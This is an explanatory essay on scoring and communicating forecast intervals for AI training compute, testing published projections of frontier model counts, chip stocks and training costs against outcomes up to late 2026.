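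The factor of 20 gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Raising the upper end of an interval slightly adds that amount to the score, but subtracts 20 times as much if the outcome is higher still. This lowers the expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above one in twenty, so the expected score is lowest when the upper end is the forecaster's true 95th percentile. The same argument applies to the lower end and the 5th percentile. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Because every interval adds its width to the score, a forecaster can't game it with a few absurdly wide intervals, as they could if the reviewer rewarded coverage alone. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) recommends the score over simple coverage for this reason.

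Model counts grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to take logarithms first. The published interval of 103 to 306 has a width of $\log_{10} 306 - \log_{10} 103 = 0.47$ orders of magnitude. A count of 400 would be 0.116 orders of magnitude above the upper end. The penalty would be 20 × 0.116 = 2.33, and adding the width would give a score of 2.80.

A score is useful mainly for comparing forecasts of the same quantity. The second column below uses the wider interval from the last section, 105 to 391, for a forecaster who gives a 10% chance that compute will be divided more evenly among models.

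| Count above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 | Score for 103 to 306 | Score for 105 to 391 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 320 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 400 | 2.80 | 0.77 |

The narrower interval scores better for any count up to 309 in its upper half. Above 309, its score quickly becomes much worse. A single result wouldn't show which forecaster was better calibrated, since a count of 200 favours the narrower interval even if the wider one described the risks correctly. The reviewer has to average the scores over many outcomes, and the average of proper scores is also proper.

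*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which scores AI systems on their forecasts of numerical quantities, compares raw scores only within a question because each score is in the units of the quantity forecast. Taking logarithms removes the units, but zero has no logarithm, so a reviewer can first add one to every count. Bracher and colleagues warn that scores for long horizons vary more and can dominate an average, especially for running totals, whose errors build up over time. They suggest looking at each horizon separately.

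Forecasters can make each outcome more informative by publishing more percentiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research groups, asked for a median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. A weighted average of the scores for the median and intervals measures how well the whole distribution fits. Kumar and Manning's 1,000 simulation runs already contain all these percentiles, so publishing them would take no extra computation.

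### Testing again after each new outcome

A reviewer who gets one outcome a year will want to check the forecaster's record every year. An ordinary 5% test isn't designed for repeated checks, because each one gives a calibrated forecaster another chance to fail. Over many years, the chance of failing at least once rises well above 5%.

A test based on betting remains valid however often the reviewer checks the results. The reviewer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the forecaster's claim of 90% coverage, using a suspected true coverage such as 70%. The reviewer multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, after a hit and by 0.3/0.1, or 3, after a miss. If the intervals do have 90% coverage, these bets are fair, and by a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The reviewer can reject the claim as soon as the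 stake reaches 20.

Three misses in a row bring the stake to 27, which is above the required 20. Two misses and two hits bring it to 5.4, which is a reason to watch the next outcome closely. If a forecaster's intervals contain only half the outcomes, the stake would typically reach 20 after seven or eight outcomes. With 80% coverage, it would take well over a hundred. Even a bet that assumes 80% coverage from the start would need about 70, so this method still needs far more than a handful of outcomes to detect mild overconfidence.

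The theorem requires each interval to have 90% coverage given everything known when the forecaster issues it, including the results of the earlier intervals. Kumar and Manning's intervals for the running totals at the ends of 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2028 don't meet this condition as a series, because they published all four in April 2025. Faster growth than they assumed could make several of the intervals miss.

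A forecaster could get independent outcomes by issuing a new interval every January for the models released that year. Model counts in neighbouring years would still be related, but the forecaster could take last year's count into account. If the intervals are calibrated given that count, the hits are independent, and each year counts as a full outcome. Forecasts for several years ahead are more useful to regulators, so it would be best to publish both kinds.

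### Pooling errors from many series

A forecaster with only a few outcomes for one quantity can test the same method on other quantities. Farmer and Lafond checked their intervals for technology costs this way, even though many of their records covered only 10 to 20 years.

Farmer and Lafond first put the errors for different technologies on one scale. A 20% error might be small for transistors, whose prices fell fast and irregularly, but very large for milk, whose price drifted down slowly. So they divided each error by the size that their variance formula predicts for that technology and horizon. Suppose a technology's last five yearly changes have a standard deviation of 10%. The formula gives a typical four-year error of about 2.7 times that, or 27%, so a 40% error becomes 1.5. For a steadier technology with a standard deviation of 3%, a 12% error also becomes 1.5. If the formula is right,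 the scaled errors for all technologies and horizons follow a single known distribution, and a reviewer can plot them together.

The study's 6,391 forecasts are far from independent. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 shares nine years of shocks with one made in 1981 for 1991. Long records also supply far more forecasts than short ones. US milk prices, with 79 years of data, account for about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond checked that weighting every technology equally made no qualitative difference.

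To account for the overlap between forecasts, they generated an artificial price history for each technology, with the same length, average change and variability as the real one, and made the same set of forecasts from it. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the distribution of scaled errors would differ from the predicted one by chance.

When the model had enough correlation between neighbouring years to match the size of the real errors, 16% to 21% of the simulated datasets were further from the prediction than the real one, depending on the measure, so the real errors were well within the range the model would produce. With about half as much correlation, only 0.1% to 1.1% of the simulated datasets were as far off. The pooled data could therefore rule out the model with weaker correlation, which no single short record could have tested.

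The study also uses some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond chose the correlation to match the errors they then tested, although fitting one number to more than 6,000 errors leaves little room for overfitting. The choice of technologies is a bigger concern. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster early in that record couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

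Applying several methods to the same data adds less information than using more data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compared forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts that link costs to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors were in the same direction and of similar size. Agreement between Kumar and Manning's forecast and Epoch AI's is also weak confirmation, because both groups used the same database and extended many of the same trends.

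A compute forecaster could pool errors across chip sales, memory production, data centre power, cloud revenue and the training compute of different kinds of models. The forecaster has to use the same method throughout, such as a trend fitted to the previous five years with an interval from the variance formula. The AI boom has affected most of these series at once, so the forecaster should also include older cases, such as the growth of supercomputers or mobile data traffic. Farmer and Lafond's error sizes may be too small for this purpose, because their study covers costs, and in exploratory work they found that production seems more likely than cost to depart from steady exponential growth. Training compute is something people produce, so it may well behave like production.

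### How often experts' 90% intervals miss

When a forecaster has no record yet, a reader can start from how other people's intervals have performed. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert in one subject but not the other. Participants were told to expect about four misses, but their intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, or about 24 misses.

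Experts' intervals contained the truth only slightly more often than novices' did. The rates were 44% and 41% on questions with percentages as answers, and 43% and 36% on questions about other quantities. Experts' intervals were closer to the truth on average, but for percentages they were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. McKenzie and colleagues asked another group of students to predict the results for percentages, and the students expected experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time. An official who trusts an interval because a specialist produced it may be overestimating experts in the same way.

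Earlier studies had similar results. McKenzie and colleagues cite hit rates of 30% to 60% for such intervals in general. For professionals in advertising, oil and money management, who gave 90% or 95% intervals, the cited rates were 40% to 60%. They also describe an American manufacturer that used its marketing staff's range of projected sales to decide the capacity of a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet demand.

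These numbers depend on how people are asked. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, cites a study that collected 80% intervals in two ways. The intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when participants gave them directly, and 57% of the time when participants gave the lower and upper limits separately. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts first gave limits and a best guess, and then said how confident they were. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. According to McKenzie and colleagues, professional auditors' 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time after detailed training.

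*The case for overconfidence is overstated* also questions whether low hit rates show what people believe. Participants in most of these studies had no clear incentive to give an interval of the right width, and they may have preferred a narrow, informative answer to a safe one. This is a fair objection to conclusions about human psychology, but it is less reassuring to someone planning with the interval, because an interval that is too narrow causes the same trouble whatever its author believed. Forecasters who publish also have reasons to prefer a range that looks informative.

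A simulation differs from a quiz answer, and there is some evidence that models forecast better than people do. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues, in which projections from past cost data outperformed experts' forecasts of energy technology costs. But people choose the ranges that go into a simulation. The noise in Kumar and Manning's growth rate and the lower bound on their largest-model share are judgements, and a modeller can be overconfident about an input just as easily as about a result.

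Individual records matter because forecasters differ. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed roughly five thousand 90% intervals from experts and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. The differences between experts seem to persist. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used 49 studies in which 530 experts had given percentiles for quantities in their own fields that researchers could later check. The experts differed from one another far more than they did when the answers in each study were shuffled at random among them.

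Experts' past performance was also useful for weighting their forecasts on new questions. Cooke and colleagues weighted experts by their results on 80% of a study's questions and tested the combined forecast on the rest. In a study with ten questions, each test used only two, so they repeated it for all 45 possible pairs and averaged the results. The performance-weighted forecast scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

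A government that commissions a compute forecast could ask the forecaster for 90% intervals on 20 quantities that will be known within a year, such as a chip maker's quarterly revenue or the power capacity of a data centre under construction. Twenty related questions provide less evidence about calibration than 20 independent ones, but they would reveal severe overconfidence long before 2028.

Without such a test, the reader can combine a starting estimate with whatever record exists. A simple way to get the starting estimate is to treat the research on other experts as ten earlier outcomes. In the first row below, these are five hits and five misses, which gives a 90% probability that the forecaster's true coverage is between 25% and 75%. The second row uses seven hits and three misses, for a reader who thinks simulations do better than unaided judgement. The later columns show the expected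 coverage after a run of independent hits.

| Starting estimate | No record | 4 hits | 8 hits | 24 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% coverage | 50% | 64% | 72% | 85% |
| 70% coverage | 70% | 79% | 83% | 91% |

If the retrodiction counts as four independent hits, a reader would expect Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals to contain the outcome about 64% or 79% of the time. That count is generous, because the same years helped to set the inputs. If the median is right and the shortfall comes entirely from intervals that are too narrow, restoring 90% coverage would mean widening the range of 103 to 306 models to about 70 to 500 under the 64% estimate, or about 90 to 370 under the 79% estimate.

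## How published projections compare with what happened

In 2022, Epoch AI projected the training compute of the largest model for selected years from 2025 to 2080. The median for 2025 was about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than three times the upper bound and almost six times the median.

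### A projection from 2022

The projection extended two trends in a dataset of more than a hundred milestone models going back to 1952. Since about 2010, training compute had doubled every six months. Before that it had doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy forever, so Epoch AI assumed that growth would eventually return to the slower rate. It built three scenarios for when:

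| Scenario | Cost of computation falls tenfold in | Fast growth lasts about | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 more years | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 12 more years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 more years | 5% |

The program simulated 10,000 paths. For each one it drew a return date $R$ from the weighted mixture and estimated both growth rates by bootstrap. It then blended the two rates:

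$$g = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w}\;g_{\text{slow}}^{\,1-w}, \qquad w = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2(R-2022)^2}\right)$$

The weight $w$ starts at 1 and falls gradually. It was meant to reach one half at the return date, but the published formula gives 0.61. If the return date is 2030, $w$ is still 0.93 in 2025, and compute grows 46-fold over the three years instead of 64-fold. The heavy emphasis on an early return therefore explains little of the miss. It matters much more for 2030, when the top of the range is almost 600 times the bottom.

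The range for 2025 reflects uncertainty about the trend but not the scatter of individual models around it, because every path starts from the same level in 2022 and follows a smooth curve. If the starting level and each yearly shock had also been uncertain by a factor of 1.5, as in the earlier example, the upper bound would have risen to about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 would still have exceeded it by a factor of almost two.

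### Which day in 2025?

Epoch AI gives one figure for 2025 without saying whether it refers to January or December. The formula counts years from 2022, so the figure more naturally refers to the start of the year. On 1 January 2025, the largest known model was still Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well inside the range.

Drawing straight lines on a logarithmic scale between the figures for 2025 and 2030 gives approximate ranges for other dates, if "2025" meant January:

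| Date | Largest known run (FLOP) | Projected median | Projected range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 | Inside |
| February 2025 (Grok-3) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 | Above |
| July 2025 (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | Above |
| January 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 | Inside |
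| December 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^27 | Inside |

The record for the largest known training run was above the projected range for most of 2025, then was back within it because the projection kept rising while the record stayed the same. By December 2026, the record is about half the projected median. Grok 4 is still the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, though undisclosed runs may be larger.

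The date chosen for the comparison largely determines what a reader learns about the method. The table of projections doesn't label its ranges, but the chart shades two standard deviations and the text gives 95% intervals for dates. The ranges are therefore probably meant to contain about 95% of outcomes. A forecaster whose intervals contain only half of all outcomes is ten times as likely to miss as one with 95% coverage. A miss would therefore be substantial evidence of overconfidence, while a hit in January would show little.

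Errors in the estimates probably don't explain the miss. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok-3 "high-precision" and based it on training time, hardware and public statements. If that means the estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, there is about a 4% chance that Grok-3's compute was within the original range. The estimate for Grok 4 is less certain, because it relies on statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as "often vague".

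The miss depends on a single company, xAI. The largest estimate for any other developer on the mid-2025 list is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is about at the upper bound. Epoch AI thought the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. xAI was founded in 2023, a year after the projection. Its first run above 10^26 FLOP used nine times as much compute as the previous record, an increase that would take about 21 months at the projected growth rate. A trend fitted to many developers' models can't be used to predict such a jump by a newcomer, but a forecaster can include a chance of one.

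Epoch AI called its results "projections, not predictions", meaning that it had extended past trends without asking whether they would hold. That is a fair defence against the charge of bad forecasting, but it doesn't help an official who used the range as a guide to 2025. Epoch AI's main stated reason for caution was that Moore's law might break down, which would have made compute lower than projected.

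### Model counts for the end of 2025

Kumar and Manning's first forecasts were for 31 December 2025, eight months after publication. Nobody has published a count that matches what they forecast. The closest is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. The total is still 33 after removing Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta hadn't released, and adding Grok 4, which came out too late for the list.

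| Released models | Forecast for 2025: median (90% interval) | Known by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 (32 to 64) | 33 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 (3 to 11) | 3 |
| Within 1 order of magnitude of the largest, new in 2025 | 14 (7 to 25) | 5 |
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude of the largest, new in 2025 | 6 (3 to 14) | 2 |

The count of models above 10^25 FLOP very probably ended the year inside its forecast interval. At the 2024 pace of about two models a month, developers would have added 12 by December, for a total of 45, exactly the forecast median. Exceeding the upper bound of 64 would have required more than five a month, unless most of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out also belong in the count. The test was easy because about 30 models were already above the threshold when Kumar and Manning wrote, and two more were enough to reach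 the lower bound.

The count of models above 10^26 FLOP is a better test, and its result is closer. The three known models are Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the total equals the interval's lower bound. If Opus 4 used less than 10^26 FLOP, as it may well have, the total is two, which is below the interval. If xAI also made Grok 4 by training Grok-3's base model further, those two count as one model and the total drops to one.

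More models could also belong in the count. Five of the 2025 models on the list, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, have no numerical estimate, and the list doesn't cover the second half of the year. GPT-5 probably doesn't qualify, because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which has a listed estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Estimates can also be revised down. Kumar and Manning reported two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, but the later list has only one released by then.

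The two counts near the frontier were still below their intervals in July. Grok 4 had raised the threshold for being within an order of magnitude of the largest model to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Five models qualified, nine fewer than the median projection of 14, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, was exactly at the threshold. Later releases and models without estimates may have brought both counts into their intervals.

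The low counts fit the relation between concentration and model numbers derived earlier. Grok 4 accounts for about 39% of the compute of 2025 models with estimates, so the formula gives about six models within an order of magnitude of it. Its recorded share will fall as the database fills in, but in mid-2025 it was well above the median of about 16% in Kumar and Manning's simulation.

Epoch AI's median scenario from May 2025 projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026. The known total is about three, so either many large runs are missing from the record or the scenario was too high. In a July 2024 forecast, Epoch AI staff gave 90th percentiles that averaged 25 such models by 2026. An outcome far below a 90th percentile isn't surprising in itself, but Epoch AI chose the number of near-frontier models in its aggressive scenario mainly to match that forecast, so that scenario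 relies on a figure that now looks very high.

Even the conservative scenario has about 10 such models at the start of 2027, less than four weeks away. Starting from three, developers would have had to release at least seven more to reach that figure. They may have done so, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a new flagship model can no longer be assumed to exceed that level.

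### Dean's forecast of the chip stock

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* was that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so the forecast was too low for that year.

Dean forecast the level much more accurately than the growth rate. Dean started from the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in March 2025, which at 2.25x a year becomes 18.4 million by the end of December. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, so the forecast was only 8% too low. Working back from 20 million at 3x a year gives about 8.8 million at the end of March. Dean's starting level was therefore about 14% too high, which offset much of the error in growth.

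Whether Dean's projection was too low depends on whether the stock includes chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimates the operational stock at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. Dean's projection was 15% above the first figure and about 50% above the second.

Growth has since slowed towards Dean's rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity, measured by operations on 8-bit numbers, had grown 2.6x in a year. Dean expected the stock to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, which requires growth of 2.24x a year from 20 million at the end of 2025.

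Dean gave no interval to score. If the two factors behind the 2.25x were independently uncertain by a factor of 1.2, as in the earlier example, the range would have been about 1.7x to 2.9x. That range would have included growth of 2.6x in 2025, but 3x would have been just above it.

Dean's forecasts for the leading companies were also slightly low. OpenAI's computing power rose from about 400,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI. Dean's growth rate of 3.4x a year for a leading company would have brought it to 1.4 million. Dean's projected path puts the combined share of five leading developers at 31% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply 35% to 45% of operational compute, though it is very uncertain how much of Google's and Meta's hardware goes to frontier AI.

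### Spending on the largest experiment

Hadshar took the replacement inputs from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024. The superforecasters' median estimate was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million.

The outcome depends on how a reviewer prices a run and whether unfinished runs count. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost $490 million, or about $10 million for every 10^25 FLOP. The same price can be applied to earlier models:

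| What the reviewer counts | Spending by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, at Grok 4's cost per operation | About $50 million |
| Gemini Ultra, at late-2023 prices | $100 million or more |
| Grok-3, only the part trained before 2025 | $225 million or more |

The second row assumes that 10^23 FLOP costs at least $200,000, which is consistent with the hundreds of thousands of dollars that Rahman and colleagues reported. The third row is based on the length of the run. Epoch AI treats about 100 days as typical of Grok-3 and GPT-4, and a 100-day run that finished by the mid-February release must have been at least half complete at New Year.

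The superforecasters' median was too low in all three cases, by a factor of 1.4 to more than 6. The experts' median was slightly high in the first case and too low in the others. A median can't be tested for coverage, but the tournament also produced the ranges for yearly spending growth that Hadshar used.

Even at the top of those ranges, spending would not reach the cost of Grok 4 until about 2050 if it started at $35 million and grew 11% a year, or about 2036 if it started at $60 million and grew 20% a year. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The ranges describe average growth over decades, so they could still prove right, but for the superforecasters' range that would require spending on the largest run to stay roughly flat for the next 25 years. This is the clearest miss among the forecasts discussed here, and no plausible correction to the cost estimates would remove it.

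### Do the misses share a direction?

The two forecasts from 2022 were mostly too low, but their errors aren't independent evidence. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of that year, and according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. A forecaster who missed that boom would have underestimated both spending and training compute. The forecasts from 2025 included the boom, and their errors go in both directions. Dean was low on growth and close on the level, while the central forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP look too high.

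Other AI forecasts have had mixed results too. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 overestimated progress on a coding benchmark and underestimated revenue. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as on track with an earlier projection. That success deserves as much weight as the misses, which tend to attract more attention.

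The direction of forecast errors may depend on what is being forecast. Forecasts of money and chips have been about right or too low, while forecasts of the number of very large models have been too high. Developers could cause both errors by buying more hardware than expected but using less of it for record-sized training runs. Transformer quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". If that continues, a simulation could project total compute correctly and still overestimate the number of very large models by assigning too much of that compute to training them.

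Incomplete records could also explain part of this pattern, because missing models lower the count. A forecast of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will therefore tend to look too high until the list is complete, even if the forecast was accurate.

The outcomes are also few and closely connected. Without xAI's two runs, the 2025 record would fall from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^26, and the known count above 10^26 would fall from three to one. The 2022 projection would then look much better and the 2025 forecasts worse. Even three independent misses would all fall on the same side one time in four if errors were equally likely in either direction.

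This record therefore supports wider ranges, particularly for quantities that one developer can change, but it gives forecasters no good reason to raise or lower every median. The upper bound for the largest run should allow for another ninefold jump, and the lower bound for counts close to the frontier should allow for a year in which one company pulls far ahead and few others follow.

Kumar and Manning's intervals for the end of 2026, the next that can be checked, are 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP and 12 to 38 above 10^26. Reaching the lower bounds from the July 2025 totals would require 18 more models above 10^25 FLOP, about one a month, and nine more above 10^26. The higher threshold is again the harder test, but its result will not be independent of the 2025 result.

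## Writing and drawing the interval for readers

Most officials who use a compute projection will read its summary and perhaps look at one chart, so the interval has to appear in both. Kumar and Manning's abstract gives 90% intervals for two fixed thresholds, including the headline range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For models within one order of magnitude of the largest, it gives "a median forecast of 14-16 models" a year. That range is the spread of four yearly medians, but readers who have just seen two intervals could mistake it for a third, very precise one.

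The introduction to the paper does give a 90% interval for this count, 6 to 35, but no single year has that interval either. It combines the lowest 5th percentile, from 2026, with the highest 95th percentile, from 2028. The yearly forecasts are:

| New models within one order of magnitude of the largest | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 | 7 to 25 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 to 29 |
| 2027 | 16 | 7 to 31 |
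| 2028 | 15 | 7 to 35 |

A regulator who read the abstract and hired enough people for 16 new models in 2028 would be short of staff in about two out of five simulated outcomes. Past counts have also varied, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021.

The subtitle of Epoch AI's report gives "over 200" models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. That sounds like a minimum, but the figure comes from the median scenario alone. The report's conclusion puts it better, with about 200 models in the median scenario and 60 to 500 in the alternatives, and the same wording would have fitted in the subtitle.

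### Giving the median with the interval

A range alone doesn't show which values inside it are more likely, so a reader might take the midpoint of 103 and 306, about 205, as the best estimate. That would be too high, because it is 40 models above the median. If the simulated counts are roughly lognormal on each side of the median, only about 28% of them are above 205.

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At home on the range?*, found in three studies that readers also differ widely in how they think probability is distributed within a range. Adding a best estimate made readers more likely to think values near the middle were the most probable, and simple graphics made their interpretations more alike.

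Political views can also influence which value readers guess from a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people's beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they interpreted ambiguous ranges on those subjects. Someone who wants the EU to raise its threshold could take "103 to 306" to mean "probably about 300", while someone who wants to keep it could read "probably about 100". Stating the median of 165 leaves less room for either reading.

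The forecaster should call this number the median, because "central estimate" could also refer to the mean or the most likely value, and these differ when the forecast is lopsided. On the same lognormal assumption, the mean of the simulated counts is about 180. If every model costs a regulator the same amount to supervise, the average bill depends on the mean, so a budget for 165 models would be about 9% too low on average.

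### Whether a range costs trust

Some forecasters leave out the range because they worry that readers will trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, and another saw the estimate with a numerical range. A third group saw the estimate and a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the average trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 7:

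| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either score, while the verbal statement lowered both. When the researchers combined their four online experiments, ranges did reduce trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for verbal statements. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

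The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article about UK unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers who saw the rate given as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was more uncertain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

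Small changes in wording also affected trust. The third experiment compared eight ways of reporting that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure barely changed trust in it. Giving the range without the figure, or writing "±99,000", lowered trust by about half a point. The ± sign had no such effect in the fourth experiment, on migration, but it would still be wrong for a lopsided interval like 103 to 306.

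The words "estimated" and "around" had no noticeable effect on how uncertain readers thought the numbers were, whether they saw "an estimated 116,000" or, in the migration experiment, "around 101,000". A forecaster who writes "around 165 models" has therefore not told readers that the forecast is uncertain.

In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. A forecaster therefore probably has little to lose by publishing an honest, wide interval, but can't count on readers noticing how wide it is. For an interval of 103 to 306, it helps to add that the upper end is about three times the lower end.

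These experiments used text about present facts and measured trust right after people read it. With a forecast, readers later find out whether it was right, and their trust may then depend on how they remember it. The Bank of England has studied this problem with its inflation forecasts.

### 80% or 90%, and how many digits

Epoch AI publishes 80% intervals and Kumar and Manning publish 90% intervals. A reader who compares them directly may think that Epoch AI is more certain than it is. Treating the simulated counts as roughly lognormal on each side of the median, Kumar and Manning's headline forecast could appear in any of these forms:

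| Level | Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | Chance of a higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 136 to 213 | 1 in 4 |
| 80% | 114 to 267 | 1 in 10 |
| 90% | 103 to 306 | 1 in 20 |

An 80% interval has some advantages over a 90% interval. Its ends depend less on the extreme tails of the distribution, which the forecaster usually knows least about. It should also miss twice as often, so a reviewer can tell sooner whether the misses come at roughly the right rate.

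For a regulator, the 90% interval is still the better headline, because the most serious mistakes come from unlikely outcomes. Forecasters' intervals also tend to be too narrow, which makes the wider one safer for planning. The 50% interval is a useful addition in a table or chart because it shows roughly where the more ordinary outcomes lie.

Forecasters should state the level next to every range, for example as "90% interval". "90% CI" is a poor label because it has at least three meanings. For readers who don't know the term, the forecaster can give odds: "we think there is a 1 in 20 chance of more than 306 models."

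That sentence would be even clearer with 300 instead of 306, since the last digit is noise. The rounded interval, 100 to 300, still contains about 90% of the simulated counts. The forecaster should keep the exact figures in a table or data file and say which version a reviewer should score.

Rounding works badly for small counts. The interval of 0 to 8 models above 10^28 FLOP is better written as "none to 8", along with the probability of at least one such model. An official deciding whether to prepare for these models would want that probability, and the published median of 3 implies only that it is above 50%.

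### Linear and logarithmic axes

Wagenaar and Sagaria found in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) that people who extend an exponential trend by eye tend to greatly underestimate it. If a forecaster writes only that compute will grow "4x to 6x a year", readers may make the same mistake. It is safer to add that compute will be about 260 to 1,300 times as large after four years.

A chart of the same forecast looks very different on the two kinds of axis. Suppose the chart is 10 centimetres tall and its top edge is at 1,296 times the starting level. The table gives the height of the band between 4x and 6x growth:

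| | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 0.15 mm | 6 mm |
| After four years | 80 mm | 23 mm |

On the linear axis, the first year's uncertainty band is thinner than most printed lines, so readers could easily think that little happens until the third year. The logarithmic axis makes every year visible, but the final year's band takes up less than a quarter of the chart, even though its top is five times its bottom. Someone unfamiliar with logarithmic scales may think the forecast is fairly precise.

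A logarithmic axis is better for training compute because a linear one hides the next two years, which makes the chart of little use to anyone planning for them. The forecaster should label the gridlines "10 times", "100 times" and "1,000 times" the starting level, and write "five times as much" beside the two ends of the final band.

Model counts usually look better on a linear axis. The median number of models above 10^25 FLOP goes from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 three years later, so every year is easy to see. A linear axis can also show a count of zero. If a chart has to show both compute and counts, two panels are clearer than one panel with a different scale on each side.

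### Tables, fan charts and simulated paths

A table is best for readers who need particular numbers, such as the count above the EU threshold at the end of a given year. A chart is better for showing how uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon. Forecasters often use a fan chart, in which shaded bands spread out around a central line. Each band represents a stated probability, and the darkest usually covers the most likely outcomes.

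The Bank of England made fan charts famous by using them for its inflation forecasts from the 1990s. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), an independent review by the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping them. To draw the fan, the Bank started with its forecast errors since 2004. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen, narrow or tilt the fan by judgement. Bernanke found that these adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and conveyed "a false sense of precision".

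The review also found that the public paid little attention to the charts and that news reports rarely showed them. Bernanke suggested replacing them with a section on uncertainty covering the Bank's past forecast errors, the main risks and, where useful, alternative scenarios.

The Bank agreed to all twelve of the review's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. But Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep the charts "for now". Their width would come only from past forecast errors, and the committee would describe the balance of risks in words.

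*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the old fan charts had been relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth.

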